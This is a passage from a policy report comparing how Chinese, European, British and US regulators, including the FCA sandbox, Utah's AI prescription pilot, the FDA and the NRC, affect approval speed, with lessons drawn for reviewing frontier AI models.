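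Many leading Chinese developers publish weights, but this is weak evidence that they are avoiding the CAC. Free weights attract foreign users who might not trust a service hosted in China, and the developer doesn't have to run the model for everyone. DeepSeek publishes its weights and has also registered its service. Users of a registered chatbot get a new version sooner if the company can replace the underlying model without another full review.

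If registration did push companies towards publishing weights, it would speed up the kind of release that is hardest to reverse.

### What the two systems can show about capacity

China's record suggests that many products can launch even when approval is mandatory. In Europe, the record suggests that products can arrive late without mandatory approval if companies are unsure how regulators will apply a general law. GovAI measures how far European releases lag behind American ones, while the Chinese lists count completed registrations, so these figures don't show that China's system is faster. GovAI's method would not have counted Ernie Bot's delay in 2023 as a lag, because Baidu hadn't launched it to the public in another country first.

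Political aims also affect the comparison, because the current pace of China's approvals reflects what the government wants as well as what it is able to do. The government wants a strong domestic AI industry and tight control of public speech, so the CAC has reasons both to approve services and to reject them. The same officials could presumably slow the process if the leadership's priorities changed.

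How long a review takes also depends on what it tests for. With enough staff, a company can check a chatbot's answers to 2,000 politically or socially sensitive questions fairly quickly. Testing whether a model can break into a company network requires simulated networks, scarce specialists and often many long attempts. A regulator that handles the first task quickly could still be slow at the second, so other governments can learn little from China's experience about how long a review for dangerous abilities would take.

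Market size affects how companies respond to a delay. Chinese developers depend on their home market and can't easily avoid its regulator, while American companies can launch at home first and in Europe later. But market size doesn't explain the gap between Britain and the EU, because the EU has many more potential customers, which should have given companies a stronger reason to launch there on time.

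The EU may soon provide better evidence of how regulatory capacity affects deployment. The European Commission (2026) expects to recruit about 40 contract staff for the AI Office during 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act. The duties for frontier models should stay much the same that year, so changes in the speed of guidance, the number of interventions and the dates of European releases would be easier to attribute to the extra staff.

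## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox gives a few firms close attention from a regulator while similar firms go through the ordinary process under the same law. Comparing the two groups is one of the better ways to see how extra time from a regulator's staff affects a new product. The main evidence comes from British finance, and several governments have since adapted sandboxes for AI.

### From application to exit

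Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016. A firm has to show that its product is new, would benefit consumers and needs the regulator's help. The steps and target times below come from the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*.

| Stage | Time | What the regulator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 2 to 3 weeks | Staff who judge whether the firm is eligible |
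| Full assessment | 8 to 12 weeks | A panel of senior officials |
| Preparation | About 4 weeks | A case officer who helps plan the test |
| Restricted authorisation, if the firm needs it | Varies | Legal permission that covers only the test |
| Test | About 6 months | Supervision under the agreed plan |
| Exit | Final report within 3 months | A decision on lifting the restrictions |

Laka, for example, wanted to sell bicycle insurance that customers would pay for at the end of each month, according to that month's claims. Staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told the company which of its planned activities the law regulates, so it knew what permission to seek. They also worked out a test plan with Laka that capped the monthly charge, so customers would know the most they could owe. Laka later won full authorisation, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate*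 (2019).

In its sandbox, the FCA mostly explains the law and grants narrow permissions. Firms must meet the same basic conditions as other applicants, but officials judge them only on what they will do in the test. Staff can also give an "informal steer", a quick opinion on how the rules apply, which the firm relies on at its own risk.

This help takes a lot of staff. *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* (Brown and Piroska, 2021) describes sandboxes as complex and costly because senior and junior regulators must work with each firm individually for a long time. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that the FCA accepted 172 of 629 applications up to the end of 2023, or 27%. In the year to March 2026, applications rose from 52 to 142, but acceptances fell from 16 to 14. Demand can therefore grow much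 faster than admissions, but the figures don't prove a shortage of case officers, because some of the 142 applications may still be pending and the FCA turns away many conventional products.

### The effect on funding

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, studied whether admission helped firms raise money. Three of the four economists worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They followed 56 young financial technology firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted these firms in five groups, so the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. In simplified form, they estimated

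*y* = β × *post* + θ + τ + error,

where *y* is the logarithm of one plus the capital a firm raised in a quarter, and *post* is 1 once the firm has entered the sandbox and 0 before. The term θ captures each firm's lasting characteristics, and τ captures conditions that affect every firm in that quarter. The coefficient β is therefore the change after entry, beyond what one would expect for that firm at that time.

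Entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000 at the average deal size. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. The effect was largest within the first year and faded after about two years.

The FCA may pick better firms, which would have attracted investors anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones deals with much of this problem, because the FCA chose both. Cornelli and colleagues also found that early entrants had not been raising more money before they joined. They then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, location and industry, and again found an effect of about 15%.

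A firm might still have applied just as its product was becoming attractive, or put off raising money until the FCA admitted it. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that entry was not random. The exact percentage is also somewhat uncertain, because firms raised nothing in most quarters and the logarithm is sensitive to how those zeros are treated. Other methods designed for such data also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

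The gains were greater for small and young firms, and for money from foreign or first-time investors, who presumably knew least about the firm. The gains were smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that the regulator's attention reduced investors' uncertainty and saved firms some legal work. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of benefits to others besides the participants.

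### The effect on waiting time

More funding may bring a launch forward, but it isn't a measure of speed. The main evidence on speed comes from the FCA itself, which reported in 2019 that it authorised groups of firms from its innovation programme about 40% faster than usual. Applications from insurance intermediaries and payments firms in the sandbox took around 60% of the standard time.

The Financial Conduct Authority warned that the samples were small and that these approval times excluded the weeks of help each firm received before applying. Sandbox firms also tended to have more complicated products, so without help they might have waited longer than the average applicant. But many sought a restricted permission, which should be easier to grant than a full one.

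Selection for the sandbox can use up much of the time saved on authorisation. Under current targets, the FCA takes 10 to 15 weeks to decide whether to admit a firm. If authorisation is then 40% faster, the firm saves time overall only if an ordinary application would have taken more than 25 to 38 weeks. This calculation combines a saving from 2019 with today's targets, and a firm can keep developing its product while it waits. Some firms probably gain more from the advice than from any reduction in the total wait.

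A separate FCA service for asset managers cut the average decision time from 199 days to 102, and the regulator attributed this to the substantial resources that it and the firms had put in. The result supports the view that capacity speeds up approval for the firms that benefit from it, but it doesn't show that the whole queue moved faster, because the FCA could have moved staff to the service from ordinary applications.

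### Riskwashing

Brown and Piroska argue that investors and consumers can mistake a regulator's attention for evidence of safety. They call this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product when it makes the product seem less risky through work that only looks like an attempt to assess and reduce the risk.

Brown and Piroska blame the design of sandboxes. A test on a few selected customers can't show what would happen if the whole market used the product. The regulator and the firm talk largely in private, so they can easily be selective about what outsiders learn. Officials also help shape the product, so they are no longer independent when they judge it. Brown and Piroska want more bodies to have a veto over financial technology, which would probably slow approval.

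The FCA can reply that it doesn't offer endorsements and tells firms not to apply for one. Sandbox firms also have to protect customers during the test. The funding results suggest that admission gives investors some real information, since it affects funding most where investors know least.

But funding was already significantly higher in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished, so investors must have been reacting partly to admission itself. That reaction may have been sensible if the FCA is good at choosing firms. About 75% of sandbox firms in the study were still operating in 2022, compared with 60% of similar outside firms. But business survival is weak evidence of whether customers were harmed, which is closer to Brown and Piroska's concern.

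The US consumer group Public Citizen warns in *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026) that firms can capture a regulator who knows less than they do, as "the regulator becomes the student". If so, a poorly staffed sandbox could be worse than none, because it would lend an agency's reputation to products that its officials don't understand.

### Utah's automated prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax state rules for a firm while it tries out an AI product. According to the National Law Review, the office's earlier partners included ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions.

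In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to let software renew prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reported that the programme went live in December. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The software checks a national database for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, it goes straight to the pharmacy; otherwise a physician takes over the case.

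The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out what the state gave up. For these renewals only, the licensing division agreed not to:

- act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise them;
- enforce parts of the rules for remote medical care, including a duty to keep records and make them available to patients;
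- discipline physicians whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber.

Utah did not waive privacy law, cybersecurity law or patients' right to sue. Doctronic's software can renew only medicines on an agreed list, which runs from vitamin supplements to blood thinners and excludes controlled substances. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human physician, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. Doctronic must report to the state every month, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

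Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check afterwards, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. These numbers are large enough to find common mistakes but not rare ones, which illustrates Brown and Piroska's point about small tests. If each patient has one renewal and the physicians find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% after 250 patients and about 0.24% after all 1,250, at 95% confidence.

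Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched those of human clinicians 99.2% of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and diagnosing urgent complaints is a different task from renewing prescriptions. The monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the software's renewals would be better evidence.

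Utah was inconsistent about whether it had endorsed the product. Under the agreement, Doctronic can't mention the arrangement in advertising without permission, and the waiver is not an "endorsement or approval" of its technology. But the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the arrangement the country's "first state-approved program" of its kind. A patient who read the announcement could reasonably conclude that Utah had judged the software safe.

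Doctors within the state's own system also opposed the agreement. In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the software should have to see a patient's existing health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available to the software with what American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

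Utah used its power to waive rules to allow a service that would otherwise have been unlawful, so the regulator clearly sped up deployment in this case. Leaving out the medical board may have saved time in 2025, but the pilot lost some legitimacy among the people whose support it would need to become permanent.

### Plans in Europe, Britain and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join an AI sandbox. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites figures from the European Parliament's research service showing that only Spain had one running as of August 2025. Five other countries were building one, four intended to, and sixteen had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox had taken in 12 high-risk AI systems. More sandboxes may have opened since then.

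The original deadline for governments to open a sandbox was 2 August 2026, but the AI omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Sandboxes probably got off to a slow start in part because the Commission had not adopted the detailed legislation on how they should operate. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that a sandbox's administrative burdens and lack of resources could outweigh its benefits. A government that opens one only to meet the deadline might give firms more paperwork and little useful advice.

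The omnibus also lets the AI Office run a sandbox for the whole EU. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that smaller companies will have priority, so the largest developers are unlikely to use it. The law firm CMS expected the sandbox to operate from 2028.

The UK Government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes an advisory scheme, announced in June 2026, that helps firms understand existing rules, beginning with legal services. The government wants to go beyond advice, and said in a House of Lords debate in March, recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*, that it intended to bring forward legislation. Until Parliament passes it, the lab can reduce British firms' uncertainty about the law but can't do for them what Utah did for Doctronic.

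US Senator Ted Cruz has proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask the White House's science and technology office to waive or modify federal rules for an AI product. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, a waiver would last up to two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. A company would have to disclose publicly that it was in the sandbox and report any harm within 72 hours. The bill went to a Senate committee on 10 September 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists no later action.

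LegisLetter also mentions deadlines as short as 90 days. An office with too few experts could meet such a deadline by approving waivers it hadn't examined properly or by refusing the difficult ones. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) places the bill within a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. The bill's supporters may see generous approval as an advantage.

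### What a frontier sandbox would need

These sandboxes mostly cover applications of AI in regulated fields such as finance, medicine and law, and few affect the release of a frontier model. A sandbox speeds up deployment most when the law would otherwise forbid the product, as it did with Doctronic's renewals. American, British and EU law doesn't generally require approval before a developer releases a frontier model, so officials have little to waive. Sandboxes can still help businesses such as banks and law firms adopt these models.

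A sandbox for a frontier model would need a limited group of outside users and agreed limits on what they could do with it. Officials would need access to the results and the power to stop the test. They would also need to publish what the developer must show before general release, and decide by a fixed date. Some governments take a similar approach to driverless cars, issuing permits that expand in stages. In return, the developer would need something of value, such as an assurance that officials wouldn't impose export controls during the test without evidence of a specified danger. The developer would also have to keep the weights to itself, because otherwise nobody could end the test.

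The limited previews of 2026 only partly fit this description. Anthropic decided for itself when to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the US government published no conditions for ending the preview of GPT-5.6. The August framework comes closer, but its secrecy meant that developers outside the briefings couldn't know what they had to prove.

The FCA's timetable would also be far too slow, because a six-month test would outlast a model's most profitable period. A shorter test, with perhaps 20 companies, could reveal weak safeguards but would probably miss rare harms. Officials could run such a test in a few weeks only if they had specialists ready before the model arrived. Even then, the test would speed up general release only for models that officials would otherwise have held back for longer.

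## The US drug regulator: staff numbers and review times

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Figures on its staff and review times go back decades, so researchers can measure how staffing affects review times much better than they can for AI. Because the FDA can refuse a product, it is a guide to what extra staff would do at an AI regulator with the same power.

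### The 1962 law and the drug lag

In the 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office. Companies had to show that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency raised no objection in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for approval before selling it. The law gave the FDA 180 days to review each application, but the agency seldom if ever met this deadline (Olson 2002). Nothing in the law enforced the deadline, and officials had good reason to fear approving a drug that caused similar harm.

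The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect on new drug launches in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced a little over 40 new drugs a year before the law, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between launches and market size to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole fall to the law.

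Critics pointed out that drug launches had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, regulation halved it, but much of the decline had other causes.

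This evidence concerns authority and strictness more than capacity, because the law changed what companies had to prove and who had to wait. The FDA then struggled to keep up, and critics complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans got new medicines later than Europeans. Olson reports that only 2% to 3% of new drugs reached the American market first in the early 1980s, because companies usually finished other countries' approval processes before the FDA's.

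### Fees in return for deadlines

By the late 1980s an average review took 29 months. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), from the US health department's policy office, mainly blames a lack of money. Applications for AIDS treatments, antibiotics and heart drugs had piled up, and patient groups joined companies in demanding faster decisions. The drug industry had long opposed paying for its own regulation, but in 1992 it accepted a bargain, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act:

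- Companies paid a fee for each application, starting at $100,000 in 1993. By 2023 the fee for an application with clinical data was $3.2 million.
- The FDA had to spend the money on reviewing new drugs, and Congress could not cut its own funding in response.
- The FDA promised to decide on most applications within 6 months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance, and 12 months for others. It later reduced the 12 months to 10.
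- The law expired after five years, so the agency risked losing the fees if it missed its goals.

The FDA's drug centre spent most of the money on reviewers, and its staff grew from 1,408 in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000. Review times fell sharply, although the figures depend on which drugs are counted and which kind of average is used. Olson gives the mean for drugs with a new active ingredient. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) and KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* give other averages. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the year to 30 September 2025, gives medians.

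| Source | Before the law | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | About 30 months | Under 20 months by 1994; under 12 by 1998 |
| KFF Health News | 33 months in 1991 | 19 months in 2001 |
| Berndt and colleagues | 24.2 months in 1991 | 14.2 months in 2002 |
| FDA | n/a | 8 months for priority drugs and 12 for others in fiscal 2025 |

Approval times can include months that a company spends answering the FDA's objections. The FDA approved Ryoncil, a cell therapy, in fiscal 2025, 58.6 months after the company first submitted it. The agency had the application for 19.4 of those months, over three rounds of review, and the company had it for the rest.

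The drug lag also reversed. By 1998 more than 60% of new drugs appeared first in the United States. The FDA approved 259 drugs with new active ingredients from 1993 to 2000, up from 170 in the previous eight years. The share of all applications it eventually approved rose from about 66% to roughly 80%. Companies may have submitted better applications once they had to pay for each one, or the FDA may have become easier to satisfy.

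### More reviewers or firmer deadlines

The 1992 law added reviewers and set deadlines at the same time, so it is hard to tell which shortened reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000, so their data include 15 years without fees. They found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff mattered much more than whether Congress or companies provided it.

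At that rate, the 372 people the drug centre added between 1992 and 2000 would have shortened reviews by about 12 months, which is most of the fall in review times over those years. But the effect can't stay the same at every staff level, because another 1,000 reviewers would then cut more than 30 months from a 30-month review, which is impossible. As in the queue formula, each extra reviewer should save less time as the backlog clears.

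Olson attributes more of the speed-up to the deadlines. Between 1971 and 1992, years with more staff tended to have longer reviews, and Congress increased the FDA's budget several times with little effect. After allowing for resources and the number of applications, Olson still found that reviews were 34% to 35% shorter once the law was in force. The agency now had to report its performance to Congress each year, and its drug centre stood to lose money if it was slow.

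Olson's estimate uses one average per year, so it could include the effects of anything else that changed after 1992, such as pressure from AIDS activists. The earlier link between more staff and longer reviews may also be misleading, since Congress might have paid for more staff because reviews were getting longer, or applications might have become more complicated over the same years. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's data on individual applications are more detailed, but nobody assigned staff at random in either study.

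Berndt and colleagues estimated the effect of the law as a whole. Approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year before 1992, and that trend alone would have brought them from 24.2 months to 20.4 by 2002. They fell to 14.2, so the law accounts for about six of the ten months saved. Most of its effect came in the first five years. Either new reviewers clearing a backlog or a one-time adjustment by the agency to new deadlines would produce this pattern.

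The combination of staff and deadlines most plausibly shortened review times. The 180-day target set in 1962 failed without resources or penalties to support it, and extra money before 1992 seems to have achieved little without an enforceable target. The 2026 executive order on frontier AI also lacks an enforceable deadline.

Deadlines strongly affect how long FDA reviews take. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period starts 60 days after submission, so the 6-month and 10-month goals allow about 8 and 12 months in total. The median total times in fiscal 2025 were exactly 8 and 12 months. When an agency works to its deadlines like this, extra reviewers would probably make its reviews more thorough but not much shorter.

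The law also reduced established companies' advantage. Olson found that larger and more experienced firms got faster reviews from 1990 to 1992, but not in the first three years after the law. This is some evidence against Londoño's fear that an approval agency would favour incumbents, at least when the agency has enough staff and the same deadline for every company.

### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

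Daniel Carpenter, the lead researcher on the 2003 study, later found evidence that deadlines had a cost. With Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, he compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* reports the results, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. For the drugs approved just before a deadline:

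- withdrawals from the market were 5.5 times as common;
- "black box" warnings, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as likely;
- companies were 3.3 times as likely to discontinue at least one strength of the drug.

Approvals had also started to cluster just before deadlines, which suggests that officials were hurrying to finish. A reviewer who runs out of time might approve a drug with some doubts unresolved. Alternatively, the FDA may decide easy cases early and leave difficult ones until the deadline, and those drugs would be riskier even if nobody hurried. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult cases too.

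The FDA rejected the finding and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. That July, Carpenter published a revised analysis, alongside a letter from the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, and still found a link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The figure of 5.5 therefore comes from the first version. Carpenter gave the Harvard News Office a lower range of two to three times for safety withdrawals.

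In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found decisions piling up before deadlines and linked those decisions to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. The bunching of approvals is fairly well established, but the size of any harm is much less certain, partly because withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the ratio considerably.

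Psychiatric Times reported that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, and expected this to be as efficient without the added risk. Carpenter's 2003 estimate supports this advice, but Olson's results suggest that an agency without deadlines might use extra staff for longer reviews.

The risk of hurried decisions could be greater for AI because the proposed reviews are short. The FDA spends an average of 7,849 staff hours reviewing an application for a new kind of drug, or nearly four years of one person's work. Doing that much work on a single AI model in 30 days would take about 45 full-time staff, slightly more than CAISI's whole budget would pay for. A model may need far less work than a drug, but an office that had to clear several models at once could easily face the pressure Carpenter describes.

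### Dependence on industry money

Fees from drug companies began as a supplement and are now the main source of money for drug review. In fiscal 2025 they covered $1.36 billion of the review programme's $1.76 billion cost, or 77%. Critics worry that this could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* describes mixed views inside the FDA in the mid-2000s. Some reviewers noticed no effect on their daily work. Others felt pressure to meet deadlines, knowing that colleagues could lose their jobs if dissatisfied companies got the fees abolished. Managers replied that the deadlines were only targets, which the agency could miss in up to 10% of cases. Even the industry's main lobby group worried that the public would see drug approval as "an industry-driven program".

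Carpenter, Chernew and Smith found that the source of money mattered little for review speed, but companies could still influence what the FDA approves or which tasks it neglects. The evidence of neglect is stronger than the evidence of influence over approvals. The first two fee laws barred the agency from spending fees on monitoring drugs after approval, and the third allowed only a little such spending. Between 1996 and 2004, the number of fee-funded staff reviewing new drugs rose from 600 to 1,320, while the drug safety office grew only from 52 people to 90. The National Academies committee wanted Congress to pay for safety work from general taxes, or at least remove most of the restrictions on fees.

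Later laws allowed more spending on safety, but follow-up still lags. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that hundreds of studies the FDA required after approval were behind schedule. A regulator can therefore be quick to approve products and slow to find out whether its decisions were right. This matters if people defend fast approval by saying that officials can correct mistakes later.

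Fees could also pay for AI testing. If CAISI charged the FDA's 2023 rate for each model, it would need fees from about 26 models a year to cover the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. Frontier developers could afford much more per model, but there are only a few of them. A regulator that got most of its budget from three or four companies might find it harder to refuse one of them than the FDA does to refuse one of its many applicants.

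### The first device of its kind

The FDA also reviews medical devices, and has charged fees for this since 2002. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) studied high-risk devices, such as heart implants. The first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than those that followed it. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs a company at least 7% of what it spends bringing such a device to market.

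Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but were considerably shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines. The first company seems to wait while officials decide what evidence to ask for, and its competitors then benefit from those decisions. Small firms were less likely to be first, perhaps because they were less able to bear the delay.

This matters for AI because a frontier model may have abilities that no regulator has assessed before. If Stern's result carries over, the leading developer will often face a longer review while the regulator learns how to assess them. GPT-6 Astra's release may have gone relatively smoothly partly because of what officials learned from the two models they held back in June.

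Capable staff could shorten this delay by writing tests before the model arrives, as the UK institute tries to do. Publishing the criteria would help too.

### The staff losses of 2025

In 2025 the FDA lost staff through layoffs, early retirement and resignations. From July to September, its drug centre lost 746 people and hired six, according to *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026), by the consultancy The FDA Group. In the same months, the centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, lost 194 and hired four. Neither centre had ever recorded such a large net loss in a year.

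If extra staff speed up reviews, losing staff should slow them. At Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's rate, the drug centre's loss in those three months alone would eventually add about two years to a review. Reviews did not slow by anything close to that, although the rate comes from a much smaller agency and is unlikely to apply exactly.

Analysts disagreed about whether reviews had slowed down. Endpoints News, a trade publication, examined the 53 new drugs that it counted as approved in 2025 and found that the FDA had met nearly all its commitments. Only two drugs took more than 12 months after the agency accepted their applications, in both cases because it had extended the review to assess new data. But RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, calculated that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter, up from an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug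 delays rise in Q3* (2025). In the second half of the year, the FDA completed 78% of approvals on time, compared with the usual 85% to 90%.

Both analyses can be right because they measured different things:

- Endpoints looked only at approved drugs, which leaves out any that were overdue and still waiting. RBC's figure for the second half also included approvals of changes to existing drugs.
- Endpoints covered the whole year, while RBC's 11% covers one bad quarter. Many of the drugs approved early in 2025 had gone through most of their review before the losses began.
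- A drug could miss its deadline without exceeding Endpoints' 12 months. The FDA approved Ekterly, a treatment for a rare swelling disorder, 12.5 months after submission and missed its goal. But this was only about 10.5 months after the 60-day filing period.

The effect on review times also depends on which staff left. When the health department announced the layoffs in March 2025, it said they would not affect drug reviewers. The FDA's figures broadly support this. In the office that leads reviews of new drugs, staff time on the fee programme fell by less than 2%, from the equivalent of 1,334 full-time employees to 1,313. At the 2003 rate, this would add less than a month to a review. However, these figures cover the year to September 2025, so they may not fully reflect departures in its last few months.

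Other offices lost more staff time. It fell by about 18% in the office that inspects drug factories, and RBC listed inspection backlogs among the causes of delay. RBC also mentioned turnover among senior officials. In April 2025, *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (Claud and Butler, 2025) had already described a review backlog that press reports attributed largely to a lack of leaders at the drug centre. Protecting reviewers isn't enough to prevent delays if a drug also needs a factory inspection and a senior official's signature. The lack of a single office that could clear GPT-5.6 caused a similar problem in June 2026.

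The FDA's own results were still good at the end of fiscal 2025. It was meeting eight of its ten review goals for that year's applications, and for each of the other two goals it had missed the deadline on only one application. More than 1,600 submissions were still under review, so the final results could be better or worse.

There is less data for 2026. The FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* counts 90 applications filed and 59 approved between October 2025 and March 2026. Approvals fell from 34 in the first three months to 25 in the next three. However, the report doesn't give review times, and the number of approvals also depends on how many applications were due for a decision. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Inconsistency?* reports that 55 novel drugs were under review at the start of 2026. The FDA had almost as many deadlines to meet as in the previous three years, although submissions to the biological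 products centre had fallen sharply.

By November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with and that one regulatory lawyer did not expect the shortage to end soon. The same month, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency had quietly shelved a pilot scheme for especially fast reviews. The staff shortage may have contributed, but the scheme was also controversial and the commissioner who started it had resigned.

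So far, the staff losses are weak evidence that cutting staff slows approval, because reviewers were partly protected and the agency had strong reasons to put deadlines first. A longer shortage would be a better test. The current fee law runs until September 2027, and RAPS's *PDUFA VIII* reports that the FDA has proposed goals for the following five years. If the agency starts missing many more deadlines before the current law expires, Congress and the industry will have to pay for more reviewers or accept longer reviews.

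## The US nuclear regulator: a well-staffed agency and few new reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the strongest case for the view that a capable regulator slows a technology. It has far more money and specialists than any AI testing body, yet only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation by May 2025. Unlike the drug regulator after 1992, it had no enforceable deadline for its decisions. But reactors also became much more expensive to build over the same period, partly for reasons unrelated to regulation.

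### How the agency reviews a reactor

Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC took over only the regulation. Its officials therefore had to answer for accidents but not for the electricity lost when plants opened late or were never built.

The NRC's budget for fiscal 2026 is $971.5 million, about 65 times CAISI's. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the staff who work directly on its safety programmes at the equivalent of 1,582 full-time employees. A new reactor goes through several steps:

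1. The company discusses its design with NRC staff, often for years before it applies.
2. Staff check that the application is complete and accept it for review.
3. Engineers write a safety evaluation, while other staff study the plant's effect on the environment.
4. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, gives its own advice.
5. The NRC holds a hearing, and opponents can contest the application if they raise an admissible objection.
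6. The commissioners vote on the permit.

Under the older of two procedures, this permit only allows construction. The company needs a second licence to run the finished plant.

### Who pays for a slow review

By law, the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2026 it expects to collect $188 million in fees for specific services, such as reviewing an application, and $631 million in annual fees. The annual fee is about $5.6 million for each operating reactor. The NRC charges $337 an hour for a reviewer's time, so a reviewer who spends a full working year on one application costs the applicant about $500,000.

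The NRC lost nothing by taking longer over a review, because the applicant paid for the extra time. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025), which requires an overhaul of the agency, goes further, claiming that long reviews "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". This probably overstates the NRC's incentive to be slow, because Congress sets its budget and extra hours billed to one applicant mostly reduce what other companies owe in annual fees.

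Hourly fees give applicants a reason to submit complete applications and answer questions quickly. But they make it expensive to be the first to seek approval for an unfamiliar design, since the company pays for the time officials spend learning about it. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, cut the rate for developers of advanced reactors, and it is now $154 an hour.

Since October 2026 the NRC has also capped the fee for each review. If a review exceeds its cap through no fault of the applicant, the NRC must finish it without charging the excess to any company. Some commenters, including companies, warned that staff might avoid work that could exceed the cap and that applicants might stall. The NRC replied that caps would encourage staff to find the most important safety problems early. Both effects are plausible, and it is too early to tell which is larger.

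### Construction before and after Three Mile Island

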